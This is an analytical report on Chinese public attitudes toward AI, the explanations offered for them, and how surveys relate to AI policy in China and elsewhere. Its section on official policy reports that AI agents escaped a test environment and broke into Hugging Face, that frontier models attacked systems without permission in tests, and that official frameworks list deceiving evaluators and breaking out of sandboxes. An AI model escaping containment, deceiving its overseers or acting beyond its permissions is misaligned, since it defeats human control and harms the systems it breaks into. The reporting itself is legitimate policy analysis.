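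A newer Pew survey also suggests that income matters beyond China. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs across 37 countries. Fear of job losses and trust in AI vary sharply with a country's income level, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

The gap in optimism about AI between emerging and advanced economies remains after controlling for age and education, but it doesn't show that economic growth is the cause, because the two groups of countries differ in many other ways.

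One such difference is the work people do. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* points out that a larger share of workers in China than in developed economies have physical jobs, such as factory work, construction and delivery, while the current wave of automation mostly threatens desk jobs. This might make the country as a whole calmer about AI, but it explains poll results less convincingly, because online polls reach too few of those workers.

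Recent trends also count against the simplest version of the growth explanation. Sheehan describes a bad job market since the end of the COVID-19 lockdowns in late 2022, with young people unable to find work and employees facing pay cuts. Yet Chinese respondents' views of AI products became more favorable in the Ipsos surveys over the same years.

S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Chinese respondents aged 55 and over feared that AI could someday eliminate their job, compared with 47 percent of all Chinese respondents. In the United States, the older group was less afraid than respondents overall, at 35 percent compared with 45 percent. The Chinese result doesn't fit the idea that a lifetime of economic growth outweighs a few bad years, since older people should then be the most relaxed about their own jobs.

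### Useful and cheap products

The Star reports that driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, robots work in hotels and restaurants, and medical chatbots help patients avoid long hospital lines. Companies have built AI assistants into the map and shopping apps people already use. Most of the leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away money and luxury cars to attract users. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a business school in Shanghai, says people find AI useful, and The Star adds that dangers such as unemployment still feel remote to them.

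Workers report benefits too. In the Melbourne survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 93 percent of employees in China said they intentionally used AI at work, and 76 percent reported gains in efficiency, quality of work and innovation. Citigroup surveyed Chinese AI users and found that heavy users gained far more than others.

People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so these figures don't show that using AI makes people optimistic. Price probably explains little of the gap with the United States, because the main chatbots there also have free versions, although users must pay to get all the features.

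People can also become more worried about AI as they use it more. In S&P Global's surveys, the use of generative AI rose by similar amounts in a year in China (23 percentage points) and South Korea (22), but 67 percent of South Koreans feared for their jobs, compared with 47 percent of people in China. Of the four countries surveyed, India had the highest use and the highest share of people who feared for their jobs (68 percent). Within China, optimism in large cities fell between 2019 and 2023 as people encountered more AI, though much of it was facial recognition, which is harder to avoid than a chatbot.

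Rapid deployment can bring AI's drawbacks sooner as well as its benefits. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, says in PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* that the Chinese government's push could bring AI into different areas of the economy faster than in other countries.

The way companies talk about AI may affect optimism as much as the products they sell. Leading American companies talk more about AGI than Chinese ones do, and Kyle Chan, quoted by IT之家, calls China "AI-pilled, but not AGI-pilled". If Chinese respondents picture a shopping assistant when a pollster says "AI" and Americans picture a machine that could replace them, part of the gap in optimism reflects different ideas of what AI is.

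### Trust that the state can control AI

Lily Kuo of The New York Times describes confidence within China that the government could stop a dangerous AI. Her article, reprinted in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), says that if an AI went rogue, Beijing could "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout" and round up those responsible.

Chinese respondents may also trust the state to control companies. According to IT之家, Bloomberg says the Chinese and American publics differ mainly in whether they expect to share in the gains from AI and whether they think technology companies obey the government. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they were comfortable with AI toys because the government would not let models produce anything harmful.

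Some legal decisions give workers reason for this confidence. Sheehan describes a Beijing case in which an arbitrator ruled that an employer had broken labor law by dismissing someone because AI could do the job. In November 2025, a newspaper of the Communist Party's main training school discussed legislation to manage job losses from automation, according to ChinaTalk.

Polls offer little direct evidence for this explanation, because neither Ipsos nor Edelman has published figures on how much Chinese respondents trust officials to deal with AI. Gillespie and colleagues provide indirect support, finding that people in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced ones to consider existing AI rules and safeguards adequate.

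Elsewhere in Asia, high trust in government to regulate AI can coexist with nervousness about the technology. In Singapore, 81 percent of respondents trusted their government to regulate AI, as did 76 percent in Indonesia and 73 percent in Malaysia. But in the following year's Ipsos survey, more than half of respondents in Singapore and Malaysia said AI products made them nervous.

State control also does not always work. The Star reports that a Chinese feminist group found tutorials for sexually explicit deepfakes circulating openly on social media, and that its attempts to report the images failed.

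### Machines as part of nature

An AI-generated summary above Kuo's article in The Straits Times says that Chinese culture sees AI as part of nature rather than as a destructive force. That claim is very broad, and researchers have tested only narrower ones.

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on a theory in cultural psychology that European Americans tend to see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings and influenced by them. Ge and colleagues therefore predicted that Chinese participants would care less about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it.

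The researchers first tested the theory. Participants chose which of seven pictures showed their ideal relationship between a person and the environment, from the environment strongly influencing the person (1) to the person strongly influencing the environment (7). Chinese participants averaged 3.62 and European Americans 4.47, a difference in the direction the theory predicts.

The main study had 116 Chinese, 127 European American and 105 African American participants. Each read about one of six imagined future AIs, with uses such as managing a home, helping students learn or protecting endangered species. They then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control that AI and to feel connected to it. The average rating for control was 3.72 among Chinese participants and 4.21 among European Americans. The gap was larger for connection, which Chinese participants rated 3.81 on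 average and European Americans 2.61.

Participants also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The percentages below follow from the published averages.

| Ideal AI | Chinese | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | 82% | 44% | 24% |
| Has autonomy | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Needs care from people as well as giving it | 59% | 31% | 17% |
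| Interacts with people on its own terms | 52% | 20% | 20% |

The overall differences remained when Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. But the Chinese participants were a small and unusual group. They were 32 on average, compared with 40 for the European Americans, and 70 percent of them were men. About a third of the Chinese recruits failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans, though including those who failed did not change the results.

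Chinese participants still wanted control, with an average score well above the midpoint of the scale. Cultural group accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers about control, so most of the disagreement was among people in the same group.

Ge and colleagues asked about people's ideal relationship with their environment in one study and their ideal AI in another, so they can't show that the people who want their surroundings to influence them are the same people who want AI to have autonomy. Another difference between the groups, such as the films they watch or the products they use, could have produced the same results.

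The participants were also describing an AI they would like to have, not predicting what real AI will do. Someone who wants a machine with feelings can still expect companies to build a dangerous one.

Surveys of general attitudes offer less support for a cultural explanation. South Korea shares Confucian and Buddhist traditions with China, but South Koreans were 20 points more likely than Chinese respondents to fear for their jobs. The other emerging economies with attitudes like China's have very different religions and philosophies. In the small comparison by Brauner and colleagues, Chinese and German participants did not differ significantly on a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI. Culture could affect what kind of AI people want without explaining much of the gap in optimism.

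### How worried are people in China about jobs?

Several recent surveys in China have asked about AI and work. S&P Global put the same statement to internet users in four countries. The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) reports on a survey of professionals by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business. *AI会不会抢走工作？* (刘, 2026) covers a study by Tencent's survey unit and Fudan University. The opinion article *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026) cites another Chinese survey.

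| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, June 2025 | 1,000 internet users | 47% fear that AI could someday eliminate their job |
| Cheung Kong, 2025 | About 11,800 professionals | 85.5% say they might face unemployment within three years because of AI |
| Tencent and Fudan, published August 2026 | General respondents | 54.3% worry that AI will take their job |
| Survey cited by Wei, 2025 | More than 7,000 people | 39.4% are concerned about AI displacing jobs, down from 60.5% |

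Differences in wording probably explain much of the range from 39 to 85 percent. The Cheung Kong survey asked what "might" happen, and people can accept that something might happen without worrying about it. It also covered industries such as IT and finance, where much of the work is done at a desk. Even by the lower figures, a large minority of people in a country known for its optimism about AI are worried about jobs.

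S&P Global's survey is the best for comparing how much people in different countries fear for their own jobs, because everyone responded to the same statement. The two-point difference between China (47 percent) and the United States (45 percent) could easily be due to chance. Yet in other polls, people in China are about twice as likely as Americans to say that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or drawbacks. A difference in fear for their own jobs therefore can't explain the difference in optimism.

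Young people are an exception. Only 9 percent of Chinese respondents aged 18 to 24 strongly agreed that AI could eliminate their job, compared with 22 percent of Americans the same age. Wei attributes the difference to their economic outlook and job prospects, which is surprising because China's youth unemployment rate is close to 17 percent. Many young people in China still have some concern, since more than a third of every age group "somewhat" agreed with the statement.

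People may also think that AI will hurt others more than themselves. Most of the AI users Citigroup surveyed expected AI to replace many jobs, but they were more divided about whether their own jobs were safe.

It is unclear whether these fears are growing. The fall from 60.5 to 39.4 percent that Wei cites suggests that they are not, but Sheehan says they have risen sharply over the past two years, among both ordinary people and policy specialists. He dates much of the official concern to 2024, when a Wuhan taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers as robotaxis spread through the city. Wong (2026), in *AI Fears Rise in China Over Robots and Job Security*, reports a dramatic change in public opinion, but readers would need to see the survey behind this claim before treating it as evidence of a trend.

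Other worries have existed for years. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) reports that in a 2018 survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent Research, 76.3 percent saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. In the survey Wei cites, the most common concern was losing one's own abilities by relying too much on AI (45.8 percent), not unemployment.

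### The last bus

Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, argues that much of what polls record as enthusiasm is fear of being left behind. She traces this fear to the 1990s, when the state restructured its industries. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. The northeast suffered most. In one industrial district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 workers lost their jobs.

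Many of these workers lost more than a salary, because their employers had also provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare. Meanwhile, the southeast was booming. Neighbors' fortunes diverged so quickly that people blamed those who fell behind for being lazy or unskilled, and the state presented the changes as inevitable. Qian says people learned that they could not stop such a change and had better adapt before it was too late.

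The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this a "last bus" mentality. In Qian's account, people once felt this way about learning English, and later about learning to code. In 2023 they felt it about AI, and more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses. In 2026, thousands lined up outside technology companies' offices for help installing OpenClaw, an AI agent.

A person in this position might tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks because they consider it too important to miss, or say they accept AI because they see no alternative. Qian argues that common poll questions can't distinguish these motives from excitement. She accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real, especially among people who did well out of the 1990s, and that a person can feel both enthusiasm and fear.

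The Tencent and Fudan survey fits her argument well. More respondents worried about losing out to people who know AI better (62.0 percent) than about losing their job to AI itself (54.3 percent). Skilled users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an index of personal anxiety, but also 20.3 points higher on confidence that they could adapt. In a poll about AI use, skilled users would look like enthusiasts despite their greater anxiety. The survey can't show whether their anxiety led them to learn AI or came from learning it.

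The rush to install OpenClaw is also some evidence for Qian's view. People installed it despite several official security warnings, which suggests that their interest did not depend on state endorsement. Sheehan quotes the writer Poe Zhao, who calls the craze closer to "grassroots career panic" than to ordinary adoption of a new technology. The state-run *Science and Technology Daily* likewise saw the craze as a sign of fear of being left behind.

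Edelman's October 2025 poll is harder to reconcile with Qian's argument, because people in China were about half as likely as Americans to expect generative AI to leave people like them behind. She could reply that people who have already adopted AI no longer expect to be left behind. But the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents, who presumably have the most reason to fear being left behind, were also less worried than the average American.

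In response to a separate Ipsos question in 2025, fewer than half of Chinese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, which also counts against her explanation. Some may still have hidden anxiety, since a person can be relaxed about a chatbot but anxious about colleagues who use it better. But the result makes it unlikely that fear accounts for most of the reported excitement.

The link to the 1990s is the least certain part of the argument. It is consistent with S&P Global's survey, in which Chinese respondents old enough to have been working during the layoffs were more afraid for their jobs than younger people. But in India, which did not go through those layoffs, 68 percent feared for their jobs and enthusiasm for AI is also high. A competitive job market may be enough to produce both the fear and the enthusiasm.

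Researchers could test the role of memory by comparing the northeast with the Pearl River Delta, the southern region that prospered in the same decade. If Qian is right, people in the northeast should be more likely than people of similar age and education in the delta to say they use AI because they feel they have to. Pollsters could also ask people whether they would still want to use AI if nobody else did. Nobody seems to have published either kind of study.

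### Which explanations apply to AGI?

Of these explanations, the usefulness of AI products tells us the least about attitudes to AGI. Someone can enjoy a free chatbot and a driverless taxi and still think that nobody should build a machine smarter than people. But experience with such products may help explain why catastrophe seems remote to many respondents, since little about everyday tools like shopping apps suggests that kind of danger.

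People may expect AGI to benefit them as past growth did, but the analogy is weak. Earlier technologies destroyed some jobs and created others that people could do. AGI would by definition be able to do all the intellectual parts of the new jobs too. Everyone's income could still rise if governments shared out the gains, but not in the way Wang's grandmother experienced.

Confidence in the state is the explanation most relevant to AGI, because it concerns whether humans could stop a dangerous system. But it assumes that they could, which is disputed. People who warn about AGI think it might copy itself, deceive its operators or act before anyone notices, in which case switching it off would not be enough. Participants in the 2021 survey on strong AI did not seem reassured, since they mentioned loss of control more often than any other risk.

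The findings on culture could matter for attitudes to AGI if Chinese people are more comfortable with machines that have autonomy and feelings, since many people would expect AGI to have both. But Ge and colleagues described systems that manage homes or check assembly lines. Wanting such a system to act without constant instructions is different from accepting a superintelligence with goals of its own.

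Qian's argument could also apply to AGI, because someone who believes AGI is inevitable has little reason to oppose it, however dangerous it seems. That might help explain why many participants in 2021 both saw an existential risk in strong AI and favored developing it. But Zeng and Sun asked whether humans *should* develop strong AI, not whether they would, and most participants named benefits they hoped for. The people who told CLAI in 2023 that a pause would not work come closer to the resignation Qian describes.

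## Do these surveys affect AI policy, in China and elsewhere?

Researchers, journalists and officials cite surveys of Chinese opinion on AI, and some base arguments on them. No public evidence shows that any of these surveys has changed a decision by the Chinese government. Polls have a clearer political role in the United States because politicians there have to win elections, but even there it is hard to show that a poll decided whether a bill became law.

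A journalist can cite a survey by quoting a percentage, and a researcher can use one to support an argument, such as opposing a ban because most respondents want the technology. Showing that a survey changed a decision requires evidence that officials knew the result and acted differently because of it.

| | Cited in debate | Used to argue for a policy | Changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes, by researchers | No public evidence |
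| United States | Yes | Yes, by supporters and opponents of AI laws | Possible, but hard to prove |
| Australia | Yes | Yes, by researchers who want stricter rules | No clear sign |

### What Chinese institutions do with poll results

Zeng and Sun end their report on the 2021 survey with policy advice. They argue against blocking strong AI, because most participants wanted it developed, but add that nobody should ignore the existential risks and that researchers should start working on them early.

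Early research would be sensible even if only a few experts saw a danger, so the case for it doesn't depend on the survey. The survey matters much more to the case against a ban, but a majority of volunteers, many of whom worked in AI, is weak support. Some of that majority might also have accepted a temporary ban.

Zeng is unusually well placed to bring such findings to officials. He sits on a national expert committee on AI governance that the Ministry of Science and Technology set up in 2019. He addressed the UN Security Council on AI in July 2023 and joined the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body later that year. But he joined the national committee before he ran the survey, and no public record shows that the results influenced its advice.

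CISS presents its polls mainly to foreigners. Its *2023 Chinese Outlook on International Security* says the center wants to reduce an "information deficit" between China and the rest of the world with a "filter-free" picture of the country, and its *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* promises an "unfiltered" view of what respondents think. CISS does publish some results that don't fit an optimistic story about AI, such as the 29 percent who rated uncontrolled AGI as a high threat. But no poll is unfiltered, because its results depend on the choice of questions and respondents.

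State media use foreign polls too. Xinhua based its September 2026 video on a finding that 69 percent of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Xinhua didn't name the survey, but the figure matches the one from the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Xinhua suggested that stronger legal safeguards could be part of the reason, which makes the poll sound like an endorsement of government policy. The figure doesn't show why people were optimistic, so it can't support that interpretation on its own.

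Xinhua also reports on worries about AI abroad. Its *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) appeared on November 16, the same day that the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI might threaten human survival. Anyone who read only Xinhua's two items on polls could conclude that fear of AI is a foreign problem.

### How public views reach Chinese rule-makers

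Experts are the best-documented channel of influence on AI policy. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write that policy ideas in China often reach the government mainly through academics, many of whom advise senior leaders. They describe how a group of these experts created the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It launched in February 2025.

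The association has ties to the institutions behind the surveys. Its address is at Tsinghua University, which also houses CISS, and its members include BAAI, which helped recruit experts for the 2021 survey. Poll results could easily reach government advisers through these connections. But Singer and colleagues trace the association's origins to a small group of worried scientists in the late 2010s and to international meetings such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, not to public pressure. They also think the government backed the association largely to gain a voice in international discussions.

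The public can comment directly on draft rules. Under China's Legislation Law, the national legislature normally publishes draft laws for at least 30 days of comment, and regulators often do the same with their own drafts. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI and gave people a month to respond. The final version, issued that July, was softer. It required companies to take effective measures to improve the accuracy of their training data, rather than guarantee it, and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public.

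It is unclear who brought about these changes. The regulator did not publish the comments it received. Companies and legal scholars had also criticized the draft, and other parts of the government wanted the industry to grow. The softening suggests that the rules were open to revision, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary people caused the changes.

Public influence is clearer in a case unrelated to AI. In 2023, legislators published a draft amendment to a public security law that would have punished clothing and speech that "hurt the feelings" of the Chinese nation. Nearly 100,000 people sent in comments, and legislators dropped the phrase from the next draft. Those people objected to a specific sentence that could have affected their own lives. A proposal on how to test frontier models would probably attract far fewer comments, mostly from specialists.

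Research on local government suggests that Chinese officials respond more when they fear trouble. In a study published in 2016, the political scientists Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare benefits to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments. About a third responded helpfully. Counties were considerably more responsive when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher authorities, but not when the writer claimed to be a loyal party member. The experiment concerned everyday services, so it is only indirect evidence about national AI rules.

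If the same pattern holds for AI, officials will probably pay more attention to job losses, which have already angered taxi drivers in Wuhan, than to the risk of extinction, which has provoked no known protest in China. The November 2026 statement from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, is consistent with this. According to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), the agency promised to monitor AI's effects on employment and provide social protection for workers harmed by them.

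### The official line on advanced AI

Chinese officials have discussed loss of control since at least 2024, and their language has become stronger.

| Date | Source | Statement on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum of the party's Central Committee | China will establish a system to oversee AI safety |
| September 2024 | AI safety framework | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
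| September 2025 | Expanded framework | AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers must improve their ability to detect and stop improper behavior |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | AI should always remain under human control |
| September 2026 | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Six risks, none of them loss of control |
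| November 2026 | Planning agency | China will speed up AI legislation |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* | AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival |

The Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for years ahead, mentioned AI oversight in a passage on public safety that also covered food, medicines and biological threats. The Chinese word it used, 安全, means both "safety" and "security". A system of AI 安全 could therefore deal with AI that escapes human control, hackers, banned political content or all of these, and the sentence alone doesn't show which the party meant.

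The 2024 and 2025 frameworks are more specific. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the loss-of-control scenario through both versions. In the 2024 version, the drafters wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that becomes self-aware and seeks power. The new principle in the 2025 version was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to an expert interpretation on the regulator's website.

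Zheng Youde (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, describes a third version from 2026, which lists behaviors that testers can look for, including deceiving evaluators and breaking out of an isolated test environment. This is a considerable change from 2024, when the scenario was entirely about future AI.

Events in July 2026 help explain the change. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Zhong Yan (2026) wrote that people had long feared such an incident, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humans completely lose control of AI, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. But Zhong firmly rejected the idea of refusing to develop AI, and blamed the incident partly on America's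 market-led approach.

Hu Naying helps run AI safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. The institute's tests had found that some frontier models would attack real systems without permission under certain conditions. In October, Hu (2026) wrote in *AI越界警示* that such incidents don't prove AI is generally out of control, but show that safeguards lag behind capabilities. Hu recommended independent tests before the release of highly autonomous models.

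Chen Yixin's essay has a different emphasis. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长* (2026) lists Chen's six risks: threats to political security, more powerful cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies on technology, disruption to social governance and changes in warfare. The first includes hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors. The Straits Times' opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. A minister of state security would naturally concentrate on spies and political enemies, so the omission doesn't show that the whole leadership dismisses the danger.

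*Qiushi*'s warning came two months later, in Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The warning ends a long paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons.

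*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It adds that some may read the article as the journal's own view, not as a change of policy. The article also does not call for slowing down. Qing recommends monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but also room for companies to experiment.

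AI legislation in China has moved more slowly than policy language. The planning agency promised in July to speed up work on an AI law, as IT之家 reported, and repeated the promise on November 3. The next day, Caixin noted that China still had no dedicated national AI law, although it has binding regulations on particular uses.

None of these statements seems to be based on an opinion poll. Qing cites World Bank figures on which countries own the most large models, and Zhong cites famous scientists, but neither mentions what the Chinese public thinks.

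### Is official concern ahead of public concern?

*Qiushi* seems to express more worry than the public does in the most recent figures. In the 2025 CISS poll, only 29 percent of respondents rated uncontrolled AGI as a high threat, and it ranked 13th out of 17.

However, CISS finished that poll about ten months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Public concern may have risen since then, but no later Chinese survey has measured it. Comparing a November 2026 statement with a September 2025 poll therefore can't show which of the two is ahead now.

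The threshold for concern also differs. Qing wrote that AI *might* threaten human survival, which is close to the modest claim that most of Zeng and Sun's participants accepted in 2021. CISS instead asked people to rate how serious the threat was. If officials had to rate uncontrolled AGI from 1 to 5 on the same list as Taiwan and American competition, many might also choose a middling score.

Chen's priorities are close to those of the CISS respondents, who rated online manipulation and foreign technology blockades above uncontrolled AI. Chen and the public could both have been responding to the same news coverage, so the similarity doesn't show that either followed the other.

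On regulation, by contrast, public demand is ahead of the law. In 2023, 91 percent of respondents to CLAI's survey on the pause letter wanted mandatory rules for large models, and in 2024, 85 percent of the students wanted the government to regulate AI. More than two years after the student survey, China was still promising a comprehensive law. These surveys may overstate the demand, but nothing in them suggests that the public is keeping officials from regulating.

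### How China changed its mind about climate change

*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) uses climate policy as a guide to how Chinese leaders might come to take large-scale AI risks more seriously. For years, China resisted binding emissions limits because it feared they would slow its development. Some commentators called climate policy a Western "low-carbon conspiracy".

Chan identifies a government study as a major turning point. Twelve agencies spent four years examining what climate change would do to China, and in 2006 they reported that it was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. China made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan in 2011, and public denial of climate change faded. Chan notes that censorship may have contributed to this decline in denial, so a change in what people say doesn't necessarily show that their beliefs have changed.

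Chan concludes that Chinese leaders must see AI safety as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand. They would not need to believe that AGI is close. In Chan's account, the leaders changed their minds because of official research into harm at home. This suggests that a Chinese study of what a runaway AI could do to the country's power grid might matter more than another opinion poll.

There are already signs of the resistance Chan describes. When Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, the state-run *Global Times* attacked the proposal as a "Cold War" tactic, according to *The Straits Times*. Zheng was milder, writing that the warnings had some basis in fact but that American companies might also be using them to gain a competitive advantage, since they had not stopped racing themselves.

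The comparison has weaknesses. China is the world's largest importer of oil and gas, so cleaner energy also made it more secure, and solar panels and electric cars became major industries. AI safety research has no export market of that size. Chan points out, however, that energy security alone cannot explain China's efforts to move away from coal, which it has plenty of.

Another problem is that policy may change too slowly. In 2007, a year after the official climate study, President Hu Jintao was still arguing that rich countries should cut emissions first and that poorer ones should prioritize development. If AI policy took as long to change, several generations of more powerful models would arrive in the meantime. But China's regulators included loss of control in their framework almost two years before the first major incident, so AI policy may already be further along than the comparison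 with climate policy suggests.

### Polls and AI laws in the United States

American advocacy groups commission polls to influence legislation. In 2024, two of them polled Californians on SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found 59 percent in support in July and 70 percent in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in support and 46 percent against.

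In its question, the Chamber told respondents that startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might leave the state. The wording produced much of the difference in poll results, which let both sides claim public support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. By then, a group of experts he had convened had recommended more transparency. Public support may have made some law more likely, but it was about as strong before the veto as after it, so it can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The content of the bills and the experts' advice are better explanations.

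Polls also featured in the 2025 debate over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. In a YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, voters opposed such a ban by about three to one. The Senate removed the ban from a spending bill by 99 votes to 1. The poll may have influenced the vote, but state officials from both parties had also lobbied hard against the ban, and senators had their own reasons to protect their states' powers.

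American voters can remove politicians who ignore them, which gives public opinion there a force that Chinese polls lack. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide many votes in the November 2026 midterms outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and strong federal legislation became much more likely. Politicians can respond to an issue because they expect to lose votes over it later, even if they have lost few so far.

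Americans are also less committed to a race with China than their leaders' language suggests. President Trump has described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", but in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. The share who called it extremely or very important was 54 percent among Republicans and 34 percent among Democrats.

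### Australian worry and Australian policy

In Australia, a democracy, public worry about AI has not led to a new law. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, found that 65 percent of Australians thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits in late 2026, up from 52 percent in 2024, Xinhua reports.

Researchers in Australia have used polls to call for stricter AI rules. In a 2024 University of Queensland survey, about eight in ten Australians agreed that preventing catastrophic risks from AI should be a global priority. But in December 2025 the government published a national AI plan that relied mainly on existing laws and dropped the mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI it had proposed a year earlier. The government did decide to set up an AI safety institute, though other governments had already done so and experts had long recommended it.

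Australians reported growing concern about AI in surveys while their government moved away from binding rules. Over the same period, Chinese officials were promising more legislation, although the Chinese public reports far more optimism than Australians do. Polls of the general public are a poor predictor of policy in either country.

### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Americans who oppose slowing down AI sometimes cite Chinese optimism as a reason. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has contrasted the 83 percent of Chinese respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI with the 39 percent of Americans who do. He warned that pessimism could cause the United States to lose its lead.

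The figures come from the 2024 Ipsos survey, which asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", so they are relevant to how quickly people adopt such products. If Chinese companies and consumers use AI more readily, China could gain more from a given model even if American models are better. The argument therefore has some force if "lead" means a lead in use.

The argument is much weaker when the lead means having the most powerful systems. For the poll to support that version, people who like AI products would also have to oppose limits on frontier development, and the government would have to follow their wishes. Ipsos tested neither assumption. The closest evidence on the first assumption is Corvino and Li's student survey, in which 80 percent expected more good than harm and 35 percent favored a six-month worldwide pause, so at least 15 percent held both views.

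That survey can't show what would happen if the United States slowed down alone, because the students were asked about a pause that would apply to everyone. CLAI also didn't ask in 2023 whether China should keep going if the United States stopped.

China might well continue developing AI, but the better evidence for this comes from its officials and companies, and a poll of consumers adds little to it. Zhong and Qing both call for human control over AI without proposing to slow its development, and ifeng reports that the planning agency wants to ease the burden of new rules on companies. Access to advanced chips would also affect whether Chinese laboratories could take the lead.

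### Is cooperation on AI safety possible?

Others use Chinese surveys to argue that China and the United States have enough common ground to cooperate. Most participants in the 2021 survey saw an existential risk, and 61 percent of the students doubted AI would be safe without cooperation between the two countries. Both findings seem to support the argument, but people can fear a technology without trusting a rival to help control it, and some of those students may have expected AI to be unsafe even with cooperation.

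Broader polls suggest mistrust is common but doesn't rule out cooperation. Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that only 17 percent of Chinese respondents in 2025 saw the United States as a friend, and that the public wanted a mixture of cooperation and containment. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* finds that people see the United States as a threat, but one China can potentially cooperate with. In the 2025 CISS survey, respondents believed the United States was trying to contain China, but they still supported trade with it. Support for trade doesn't guarantee support for an agreement on AI, however, because trade brings visible benefits and an AI agreement might require China to reveal sensitive information.

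Chinese experts argue for cooperation without relying on polls. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of essays from CISS. In it, Xiao Qian writes that many experts in both countries share similar concerns about where AI is heading, and recommends joint discussions on safety testing and better communication about major incidents. Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors. Neither essay mentions CISS's own finding on uncontrolled AGI, though it would have been an obvious one to cite if Xiao and Sun thought public concern would be persuasive.

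Diplomacy is stronger evidence that some cooperation is possible. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. According to ifeng, they confirmed this in September and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. After they met again in November, Trump said they would create "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs notes that China's account of the meeting gave few details.

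These agreements are modest, and none limits how powerful a model either country may build. A survey could help negotiators judge what stricter limits the Chinese public would accept, but it would need to ask about a specific bargain, such as whether China should let outsiders inspect its largest AI projects if the United States did the same. The wording would need care because the basic terms are shifting. In September 2026 Trump began to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry took note of the change. If that usage spreads, people asked about "superintelligence" in a poll might answer about chatbots instead.
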